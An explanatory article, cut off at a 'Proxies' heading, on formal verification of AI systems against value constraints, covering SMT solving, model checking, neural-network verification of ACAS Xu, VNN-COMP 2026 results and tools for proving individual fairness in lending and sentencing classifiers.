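# Formal verification of AI decisions against human values, and why it is harder than verifying performance

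## What a formal proof says that a test score does not

Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a model of a system satisfies a specification in every case the model allows. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that now use such proofs on hardware or software.

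Developers of AI systems mostly rely on performance metrics, such as accuracy, which average results over a set of cases into a single number. But many people also want an AI system's decisions to respect value constraints, which are requirements that express a moral, legal or social value such as fairness, consent or truthfulness. They are interested in proof because an average is a poor fit for these requirements. Someone who asks for consent, for example, usually means every time.

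### Model, specification, proof

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the standard procedure. An engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and a specification, which is the property to check. The verifier returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a concrete input or sequence of events that breaks the specification. Every verification claim therefore includes a model of the system and its environment, a specification, and a proof that the model satisfies the specification. The proof holds only for that model and specification.

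A small loan program shows what that means. Suppose it reads an applicant's annual income and total debt, both in thousands of dollars, and the number of late payments on record. It computes

score = income − debt − 10 × late payments

and approves the loan when the score is 30 or more. The lender wants to protect people who already owe too much, so the specification is: never approve an applicant whose debt exceeds their income. The proof is short. If debt exceeds income, then income minus debt is negative. A count of late payments cannot be negative, so subtracting ten times that count never raises the score. The score stays below zero and cannot reach 30.

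Now suppose the lender's database stores −9 in the late-payments field for anyone without a credit history. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 60 scores 40 − 60 + 90 = 70 and gets the loan. The proof contained no mistake, but it relied on an assumption about the data that this record violates. *Sciduction* (2012), a position paper on verification methods, makes the general point that engineers can miss bugs when their model of the environment is wrong.

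A result about a model carries over to the real system only if the model is faithful to that system and someone can check that it is. In *Model Checking*, their 2007 Turing Award lecture, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis wrote that exact models were fairly easy to build for digital circuits and harder to build for software, and that nobody yet knew how to build models at the same level of detail for hardware and software running together. A model of a lending office would also have to include the people who work there.

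### How a computer finds the proof

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. To prove that a program meets a specification, an engineer uses the solver to search for a violation. For the loan program, the constraints are that debt exceeds income, that late payments are zero or more, and that the score is at least 30. No numbers meet all three, which proves that no violation exists. Without the constraint on late payments, the solver can return 40, 60 and −9, the counterexample above. The survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* explains how two procedures alternate inside the solver. One treats each inequality as a true-or-false symbol and looks for truth values that fit the logic. The other checks whether any numbers fit those truth values. Given "a is below 3, and a is either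 at least 3 or at least 5", the logical procedure chooses the combination "a is below 3 and at least 5". The arithmetic procedure finds that no number fits and adds a constraint that excludes this combination. The logical procedure then has no options left.

The choice of arithmetic is part of the model. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes a program that searches a sorted list by adding two positions and halving the sum to get the midpoint. With ordinary whole numbers, the midpoint always lies between the two positions. But signed 32-bit integers cannot represent 2³¹, so when both positions equal 2³⁰, their sum wraps round to −2³¹ and the program looks up a negative position. A solver would miss this bug if it assumed ideal integers, but finds it when it assumes 32-bit arithmetic.

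Model checking suits systems that unfold over time. A model checker exhaustively searches the states or runs of a system model for a violation of the specification, which engineers usually write in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Suppose the lender promises to send no refusal letter until a person has reviewed the current version of the application. A model checker follows every possible order of events and might return this one: the applicant submits, an officer reviews, the applicant corrects the income figure, the system sends a refusal. The fault is that the application was still marked "reviewed" after the correction. According to Emerson and colleagues, such traces are so useful in debugging that some people run model checkers just to get them. The main obstacle is what they call state explosion. A system of n components with m states each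 can have mⁿ joint states. Ten applications with five stages each can have almost 9.8 million, while plain enumeration can handle about a million. Compact representations of large sets of states have raised that limit enormously for some systems, but not for all.

A verifier is sound if it never calls a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. (*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine.) Many tools give up completeness for speed. Suppose one tracks only the range of each quantity in the loan program, with income and debt each between 0 and 200. The ranges don't capture the fact that debt exceeds income in the cases at issue, so the tool computes a highest possible score of 200, cannot rule out an approval, and fails to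 prove a true specification. If it offers an income of 200 and a debt of 0 as a counterexample, that is a false alarm, because the specification covers only applicants whose debt exceeds their income. Albarghouthi similarly divides neural network verification into "complete" methods, which solve constraints, and "approximate" methods, which compute with whole sets of inputs. For programs in general, no sound verifier can also be complete.

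### An average, a rare event and a "never"

Consider three things the lender might say about its program.

"It is 95% accurate" is a claim about an average. Here accuracy means the share of applicants for whom the decision matches whether they would in fact repay. To check the figure, the lender draws n cases independently at random and counts the correct decisions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured share misses the true share by e or more is at most 2·exp(−2ne²). Setting that chance equal to d and solving for n gives

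n = ln(2/d) / (2e²).

For a margin of one percentage point (e = 0.01) and 99% confidence (d = 0.01), n is about 26,500. Testing is attractive because this number does not depend on how complicated the program is or how many different applicants could exist. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, about 106,000, which is still feasible for a large lender.

The guarantee covers only the distribution that the lender sampled. If the lender sampled last year's applicants and then opens branches in another region, the bound no longer applies. Lenders can also observe repayment only among people who receive a loan. And the average doesn't show which applicants the program gets wrong. A program that is wrong about every applicant from a small town that supplies 5% of applications, and right about everyone else, also scores 95%.

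"It approves an overindebted applicant less than once in a million decisions" is a claim about a rare event, so it takes far more testing to support. If the true failure rate were one in a million or higher, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be at most (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 million. Bounding the rate at one in a million with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3 million trials if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does. Within that bound, a lender that makes ten million decisions a year could still expect up to ten bad approvals a year.

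The claim "It never approves an overindebted applicant" covers every possible input, so testing a sample cannot establish it. Even if the sample contains no failures, the system may still have a failure rate above zero, or a fault that appears only on untested inputs. If the set of inputs is small enough to test completely, the complete test amounts to a proof. Otherwise the claim needs an argument that covers all inputs together, like the short one about negative scores above. Wing says the advantage of formal verification is that it removes the need to test values one by one, which nobody can finish when there are very many or infinitely many.

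### Two senses of "harder"

The claim that value constraints are harder to verify than performance metrics combines two questions. One is whether value constraints are harder to write down, and the other is whether, once they are written, it is harder to prove that a system satisfies them.

Performance is no easier to prove formally than conformity with human values. To prove that the loan program will be right about 95% of next year's applicants, someone would need a formula for who will apply and which of them would repay, and nobody has one. Wing proposes stating the assumptions about the data openly. She writes the problem as D, M ⊨ P, which means that the model M satisfies the property P given assumptions D about the data. But she recognizes that the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones that went into building M, which makes it unclear why anyone should trust them, so she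 suggests checking them separately by statistical means. Demanding a proof for every possible distribution would not help, because any program that makes mistakes has zero accuracy on a distribution made up only of the cases it gets wrong.

So "verified performance" nearly always means measured performance, which is a different kind of claim from a proved value constraint. The rule about overindebted applicants took a few lines to prove, while the 95% accuracy figure has no proof. A lender satisfied with measurement could also use the same 26,500 cases to estimate how often its program breaks a value constraint, provided someone can recognise a violation. A fair test of whether values are harder to verify than performance must therefore compare proof with proof or measurement with measurement.

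Some value constraints require harder proofs because they are relational, meaning they compare two or more runs of a system. For example, a rule might require that two applicants who differ only in sex receive the same decision. No single decision can break that rule, so the verifier has to reason about two copies of the program at once. This difficulty is not unique to values. Robustness, which Albarghouthi calls the most-studied correctness property of neural networks, is also relational because it requires that a small change to an input leave the output unchanged.

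Performance can be hard to specify formally. Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a picture, which is why Albarghouthi calls a full proof of correctness unrealistic in deep learning. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, describes formal specifications for perception components as "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write. Accuracy tests avoid the problem by using examples that people have labelled. Seshia and colleagues suggest another approach, specifying the whole system instead of the component. For example, a specification can require a car to keep a minimum distance from other objects, whatever its vision software does internally.

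That second escape works because people broadly agree on what a safe distance is for, but they agree less about values. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe a factory that pollutes a region and also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory for the good of the community, another opposes it for the same reason, and neither has misunderstood the value. Tzeng and Dignum leave open what "correct" alignment with values would look like. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) ask whether regulators, designers, users or others should supply ethical requirements. They also distinguish verification, which checks a system against its requirements, from validation, which checks whether the requirements are what people actually want. A proof contributes nothing to validation. Ordinary engineering has a milder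 form of this problem. According to *Sciduction*, specifications in industrial practice are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent. An engineer can often repair a gap in a circuit's specification by asking what the circuit is for, but in the factory case the dispute starts with that question.

Even a rule that everyone accepts needs grounding, the step that decides from real data whether a symbol in the specification is true. For example, "the applicant consents to a credit check" is one symbol in a formula, and someone has to decide whether a box that was already ticked when the page loaded makes it true. A proof about consent takes that decision as given. Charisi and colleagues describe the same problem in robots, where there are many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into the discrete statements that logic requires.

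One could try using examples instead of formulas for values, as is done for accuracy. Charisi and colleagues mention using a set of scenarios that test particular ethical choices, or a statistical envelope around a large collection of test cases. But passing every scenario shows only how a system behaves in a sample of situations, so it can't prove that the system never violates a value. If the designers picked the scenarios by hand, even the figure of 3 million trials doesn't apply, because that calculation assumes random draws.

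## Aircraft collision avoidance: an agreed specification

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses sensor data about the aircraft and a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, to advise whether to turn. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified an early prototype in which neural networks produce the advice, and researchers still use those networks to test verification tools. It is a useful baseline for value constraints because there is little disagreement about what the system must do, such as never reporting a clear path when another aircraft is about to hit.

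The prototype consists of 45 networks. Each takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a weak right turn, a strong left turn and a strong right turn. The prototype outputs the advice with the lowest score. The networks are small, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

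Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including the two below. D and d stand for distances that engineers have to choose.

1. If the intruder is at least D away, "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.
2. If the intruder is at most d away and on a collision course, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Engineers might disagree about the exact value of d, but they can settle it by working out how much time an aircraft needs to turn. Grounding the term "distance" is also fairly easy, because sensors measure it. The proof doesn't cover faulty sensors, and it applies only to the advice at a single moment. Proving that the two aircraft actually miss each other would require a model of how both of them fly afterwards.

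To check the second property, a verifier searches for an input that violates it. Such an input has a distance of at most d, has angles and speeds that put the intruder on a collision course, and produces a "clear of conflict" score no higher than any of the other four. Checking the first property takes four searches, one for each kind of turn that might score as low as "clear of conflict".

### Reluplex and the worst case

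Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weighted sums are linear, and the simplex method has long been an efficient way to decide whether a set of linear constraints can all hold. ReLU is not linear, but it splits into two linear cases. The neuron is either active and outputs the weighted sum, or inactive and outputs zero. A verifier could try every combination of cases, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier dedicated tools had only handled networks such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

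Reluplex, their algorithm, puts off the choice between cases for as long as possible. It represents each neuron by two variables, its value before ReLU and its value after. It starts by setting every variable to zero, then looks for a variable outside its permitted range or a pair in which the second value isn't the ReLU of the first. It corrects that fault and adjusts other variables so that the linear equations still hold. This may cause a new fault, which the algorithm corrects in a later step. Sometimes it has to guess whether a neuron is active or inactive, and go back if the guess leads to a contradiction. But Katz and colleagues found that it could ignore many of the neurons, and it verified networks about ten times larger than any verified before.

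Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a method that always decided quickly whether a counterexample exists would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

One member of that family is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test networks, designed by Edoardo Manino, that encode 3-SAT problems. One way to encode a problem is to make each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause above then becomes a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron returns 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true, so the total over all clauses is zero only if every clause is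 true. To rule out values in between, the network also computes the total of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1, and positive anywhere between them. A verifier that searches for an input with both totals at zero is therefore solving the 3-SAT problem.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and practical problems are often easier. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give the example of mixed-integer linear programming, a related and equally hard problem. Its solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware. Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has also become faster. Ladner and colleagues write that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In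 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances in the competition, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The winning tool took 13 seconds on one instance that eight of the thirteen tools failed to settle.

The tools proved the property in 139 of the 186 instances and found a counterexample in the other 47. So a trained network may fail to meet even an uncontroversial specification.

### Bounding and splitting

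The best current tools combine two techniques. They calculate bounds on what the network can output, and when the bounds are too loose they split the problem into smaller ones. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. This holds because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1.

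The simplest bounds are intervals. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x). Adding the two intervals gives bounds of 0 and 2 for y, which isn't enough to prove the specification. The bounds are too loose because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons can't both return 1 for the same x.

Splitting the input range at 0 recovers that fact. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always inactive, so y = x and is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron is always inactive, so y = −x and is again at most 1. Since y stays below 1.5 in both halves, the proof is complete. In this method, called branch and bound, the tool calculates bounds for a region and discards the region if the bounds prove the property there. Otherwise it splits the region, or splits a neuron into active and inactive cases, and tries again on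 each part. Most tools also test individual inputs to look for counterexamples.

But the number of parts can double with every split. Suppose the tool has to prove that the outputs of N copies of the small network, each with its own input, add up to at most N + 0.5. With interval bounds, each input that the tool has not yet split contributes 2 to the bound instead of 1. Even one unsplit input raises the bound to N + 1, so the tool must split all N inputs in every branch, which produces 2ᴺ regions, or more than a million for 20 inputs. Splitting on neurons has the same problem. N undecided neurons, which could each be active or inactive somewhere in the region, have up to 2ᴺ combinations of cases, and in the worst case the tool has to check them all.

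Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron with a straight-line formula instead of a pair of numbers. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So in the original example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. The x cancels when these bounds are added, so y is at most 1 and the total for N copies is at most N, without any splits.

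Linear bounds don't always suffice by themselves. Consider the expression from the 3-SAT encoding, f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), but now for x between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 0.5. Suppose the specification is that f is at most 0.6. An upper bound on f needs a lower bound on the second neuron, and ReLU(z) is always at least a·z for any slope a between 0 and 1. This gives

f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − a(2x − 1).

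The best choice is a = 1/4, which makes x cancel and leaves a bound of 0.75. That is too high, so the tool splits at x = 0. On the left, both neurons are inactive and f is 0. On the right, ReLU(x) is x, and the bound becomes x − a(2x − 1), which equals 0.5 when a = 1/2. This one split completes the proof without determining whether the second neuron is active on the right.

α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition in 2026, works on this principle. It searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that developers use to train networks, and it feeds the information from each split back into the bounds. Graphics processors let it handle many regions at once.

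### What the tools can verify in 2026

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition between tools of this kind. Each test instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it fails to answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a family of instances) scores 100.

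Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in 2026, because Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University entered two each. A year earlier, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams, one of which withdrew. The main track also grew, from 16 benchmarks to 24. These were the top five tools there in 2026:

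| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances solved, of 3,373 | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

Vibecheck, which came second, is one of the Stony Brook tools. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

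The winner solved 94% of the instances. Of the 209 it didn't solve, 190 came from five image classification benchmarks. A network's size alone doesn't predict difficulty well. The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. The benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, uses networks of only about 70,000 parameters. Its designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify, and the winner still solved only 123 of the 200 instances.

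Properties also differ in scope. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible encounters, which is feasible with five inputs. A typical property of an image classifier covers one photograph and the images that differ from it very slightly. Proving that property for a thousand photographs does not guarantee that it holds for the next one. Verifying that a value constraint holds in every case requires a property that covers whole regions, and the competition contains few of these for networks with many inputs.

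A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner's only mistake was in a benchmark built to catch such errors, whose designers hid counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, far more than any other tool. This may be a real advance, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed there because the benchmark's designers had already removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

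Many verifiers assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so an input very close to the boundary may break the specification in one arithmetic and not in the other. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result as evidence against a tool that reports a proof.

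### Proving an accuracy figure

As with the loan program, engineers can prove that ACAS Xu never does a specified thing, but they have to estimate its performance, because proving how often it prevents collisions would require knowing how likely each kind of encounter is.

The competition does include something close to a proved performance metric. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no small change to the image would alter the answer. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, computed it for six image classifiers whose training was meant to make such proofs easier. He used 10,000 test images for each and allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for two of the networks, when each colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255:

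| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images on which the verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The true figure must lie between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, depending on how many of the unfinished proofs would have succeeded. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but because these ranges overlap, it is unclear which network withstands small changes better. Certified accuracy depends partly on how much computing the proofs need. Across all six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 images after spending more than 830 hours of computing on them. Measuring ordinary accuracy only requires running the network once per image.

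Each image has its own proof, but certified accuracy is measured on a sample, so generalizing it to future photographs requires the same statistical reasoning as any other test score.

Accuracy can be proved when both the distribution of inputs and the right answers are known exactly. One could divide the possible inputs into regions, prove that the network is right throughout some of them, and add up those regions' probabilities. If the total is 97%, the accuracy is at least 97%. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on accuracy for small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. There are finitely many lists, and a simple formula gives the right answer for each, so running a network on every list would be a proof. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on an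 understanding of how the network finds its answer, and found that a more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds. There is no formula that gives the right answers for loan repayments.

Accuracy is not easy to prove, and proving it would still leave other properties of a model unknown. Vidal and Ferry stress that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in fairness and robustness.

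### Properties closer to values

Most of the competition's benchmarks concern robustness or engineering limits, and none concerns fairness. For example, one checks whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within the limits of the transmission lines, and another checks whether a controller keeps a small aircraft stable.

The specification closest to a human value is safeNLP, which is partly about honesty. Its designers cite European legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. They took sentences in which people ask this, made variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that holds all the variants of each sentence. The specification requires a small network to put every point in the box in the same class as the original sentence. A second set of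 sentences contains requests for medical advice.

The two best tools settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. The networks have only 128 neurons in their hidden layer, so the proofs were not especially hard, but it is difficult to say what they establish about honesty. A point in the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and a counterexample at such a point is harmless. Someone may also ask the question in words that fall outside every box, which the proof doesn't cover. Even when the question is recognised, the chatbot still has to answer it truthfully. In ACAS Xu, the network's inputs are the quantities that the specification is about, whereas in safeNLP the link between the inputs and the value depends on another model that nobody has verified.

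Until recently, researchers could not even write some value constraints in the competition's standard format. VNN-LIB 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so it could not refer to a second run of the same network. Relational properties, including many definitions of fairness, need that second run. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround, which was to merge two copies of a network into one larger model and verify that. But the merged model isn't the one people use, and the verifier can't use the fact that the copies are identical to share bounds between them.

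Version 2.0 lets researchers declare several networks and state that one is equal to another. To show that a score never falls when a certain input rises, a researcher declares the network twice, with inputs x and x′ and outputs y and y′. The verifier then searches for a violation, a case in which x′ is higher than x for that input and equal to x for all the others, but y′ is lower than y. Version 2.0 also lets researchers specify the type of number, such as 64-bit floating point, which determines the arithmetic the verifier must model.

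The 2026 competition included 50 instances of this kind, which tested whether scores in the ACAS Xu networks consistently move in one direction. Only five tools returned any results, compared with thirteen on the ordinary ACAS Xu properties. Four of the five solved every instance, and all 50 properties were false. This is a defect in the networks only if the scores ought to behave that way, which is a question for aviation experts.

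## Lending and sentencing classifiers: proving fairness

Banks use classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, and some courts in the United States use them to predict who will commit another crime. The best-known court tool is Northpointe's COMPAS, a risk score that judges have consulted in bail and sentencing decisions. Hardly anyone disputes that such classifiers should be fair, but the requirement is hard to write down because fairness has several reasonable definitions, and a classifier can meet one while badly failing another.

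The definition that suits formal verification best is *individual fairness*, which says that no two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or sex, may get different outcomes. If s stands for the protected attributes, x for everything else the classifier knows about a person and f for the classifier, the rule is

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for all x, s₁ and s₂.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2012) proposed a broader version in which similar people must get similar outcomes, so someone must define how similar two people are for the task at hand. The narrower rule needs no such measure because it compares only people who match in everything except the protected attribute. It amounts to a flip test, which changes that attribute, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the outcome changes.

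### Two copies of one classifier

Suppose the loan program from earlier also adds 5 points to the score of every man. To check it for individual fairness, an engineer gives the solver two copies of the program with the same income, debt and late payments, one for a woman and one for a man. The solver searches for figures that put her below 30 and him at 30 or above. It can find an income of 28 with no debt and no late payments, which gives her a score of 28 and him 33. Without the bonus, the two formulas would be identical, so no such figures could exist. That would prove the program fair for every possible applicant.

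Here the shared terms cancel, so his score minus hers is always 5. In a neural network, changing the protected attribute can switch some neurons on or off, and then the shared inputs no longer cancel. The verifier has to analyze two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons and, in the worst case, squares the number of combinations of active and inactive neurons.

Individual fairness is also harder to check than robustness because it has no fixed starting point. To prove that a classifier is robust around one photograph, a verifier can run the network on the photograph once, treat the output as a known number, and search the small region around the photograph using a single copy of the network. With individual fairness, neither output is known in advance, and the shared inputs range over every applicant the form allows. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) sorts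 properties by these same two differences, how many runs they compare and whether they apply near particular data points or over the whole input space. Individual fairness is both relational, because it compares two runs, and global, because it covers the whole input space, which is the harder combination.

Biswas and Rajan (2023) built Fairify, an early verifier of this kind. It divides the input space into regions, removes neurons that have no effect within a region and passes the remaining network to an SMT solver. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports Fairify's results on 25 classifiers from the fairness literature. It found counterexamples in 19, left 6 undecided and proved none fair. On one classifier that predicts income, Fairify got through only 21 of 16,000 regions in 178 minutes. It found counterexamples in 15 of those and could not settle the other 6.

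HyFair, a newer tool described in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), finds counterexamples much faster. It turns the two copies into a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron that records whether it is active. The solver then looks for the two matching people whose scores differ most. If those scores differ by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network counts as fair.

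Akash and colleagues tested HyFair on 20 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. Twelve of these predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, and eight predict whether a bank's client will sign up for a service. HyFair found unfair pairs in 18 of the 20. Akash and colleagues report that they certified the other two, but their results also show that Fairify found unfair pairs in both. Either one of the tools is wrong or the two were checking slightly different properties. HyFair's solver also had a limit of 100 seconds, and running out of time without finding a counterexample does not prove that a network is fair. So it is unclear whether any of these ordinarily trained networks is individually fair. Most of them could not be certified because they break the fairness rule, not because the verifiers were too weak.

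HyFair also searches for the most severe unfairness. For a given person, it tries every combination of protected attributes and counts how many of 20 score bands, each 0.05 wide, the results fall into. In one census network, the worst cases covered 19 bands, so changing only the protected attributes could give such a person almost any predicted chance of having a high income. These cases were rare, about 4 of the 2,245 counterexamples on average. This part of the search is random, so it can't rule out worse cases. Proving that nobody's scores ever fall into more than k bands would take k + 1 copies of the network, which quickly requires too much computation as k grows.

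### How equal is equal?

Even this narrow definition has different versions. Zhang and Sun require the two people to get the same decision, while Akash and colleagues require their scores to be within 0.05 of each other. Suppose a bank approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. If a woman scores 0.49 and the matching man scores 0.52, their scores meet the second requirement, although only he gets the loan. If they score 0.70 and 0.90, their scores don't meet it, although both get the loan.

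Another version counts people as similar even if they differ slightly in an unprotected attribute. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use one in which weekly working hours may differ by one. This works for them because they prove it only around a limited set of people. If a lender demanded it for every possible applicant, the result would be absurd, because working hours could never affect the decision when everything else about the applicants was the same. A woman who works 40 hours would have to get the same decision as a man who works 41, who would have to get the same decision as a woman who works 42, and so on.

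### Building fairness in

Since ordinary training so often produces unfair networks, several groups have tried to produce fair ones directly.

Zhang and Sun start with a network that is provably fair and try to keep it fair during training. A provably fair network is easy to make. If all its weights are zero, it gives everyone the same answer, which is fair by this definition but useless. They used small random weights instead, and Fairify proved all six of their starting networks fair, in 2 to 38 minutes each. The one for census data was 75.4% accurate, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

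During training, the algorithm sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with a random different value. Zhang and Sun choose how often this happens so that, on average, the updates that would make the network depend on the attribute cancel out. The words "on average" weaken the guarantee. Their main theorem says that the network is "expected" to be fair after an update, and the argument relies on an approximation that holds for small steps. They conclude that the finished networks are provably fair, but they ran the verifier only on the starting networks and tested the finished ones on data. Those tests went very well. In all nine combinations of dataset and attribute, flipping the attribute changed no prediction for anyone in the test set. These are five of the nine:

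| Prediction task (attribute) | Predictions that survive a flip, standard training | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 96.36% | 83.30% | 83.23% |
| Credit risk (sex) | 87.00% | 75.50% | 75.00% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS data (race) | 90.11% | 72.53% | 67.75% |
| Patient mortality (sex) | 64.10% | 80.70% | 80.70% |
| Passing the bar exam (sex) | 25.60% | 84.41% | 84.40% |

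The average loss of accuracy over all nine was about 0.7 percentage points, though on the COMPAS data it was nearly 5. The bar exam result is odd, because if fair training loses almost no accuracy, it is hard to see why standard training produced a network that relies on sex for three quarters of its predictions. Fair training took 122 seconds on the census data, about 2% longer than standard training. The networks were small, with 124 neurons in their hidden layers.

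ProF, a tool by Ma and colleagues, repairs a network after training. For each of 100 people from the training data, it uses bound propagation to compute a region containing every output that the layers before the last can produce as the person's protected attributes vary. It adjusts those layers to shrink the regions, then solves a mixed-integer program for the smallest change to the last layer that puts each region entirely on one side of the decision boundary. If the solver succeeds, no change to the protected attributes can alter the decision for any of the 100 people. A repair took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points.

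The proof covers only those 100 people. For everyone else, Ma and colleagues measured the improvement on four datasets. On average, the share of people whose decision depended on the protected attribute fell from 10.56% to 0.43%. The biggest drop was for age in the COMPAS data, from 44.86% to 0.49%. This is good evidence that the repair generalises, but a lender that promised never to discriminate would still break that promise to some people.

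SMiLE, the method of Francobaldi and colleagues, gives a proof over the whole input space. It adds two small auxiliary models that compute lower and upper limits for the main network's internal values, and clips any value that falls outside them. Because the final score then depends only on values within the limits, the verifier can ignore the main network, however complicated it is, and reason about the small models. Training alternates between finding pairs of people whose scores violate the property and adjusting the weights to remove the violation, until the verifier proves that no such pairs remain. This worked for all 15 networks in their fairness experiments, which used data on reoffending (from COMPAS), law school admission and local crime rates, with race as the protected attribute.

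SMiLE limits how far the score moves when race changes, but the decision can still change. For the COMPAS data, the limits ranged from 0.2 to 1 on the logit scale, where a score is the logarithm of the odds. With a limit of 1, changing someone's race could move the predicted probability of reoffending from 38% to 62%. With a limit of 0.2, it could move the prediction from 47.5% to 52.5%, which still crosses a cut-off of 50%. The proof does guarantee the same decision for anyone whose score is further from the cut-off than the limit. Francobaldi and colleagues use this reasoning to certify individual answers in a robustness experiment, and a court could use it to decide which cases need a closer look.

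In this literature, "Compas" is a dataset of about 6,000 defendants on which researchers train their own small networks. These proofs apply to those networks, not to the COMPAS tool itself. Northpointe's software is proprietary, so outsiders have no access to its model and can't verify it.

### Proxies

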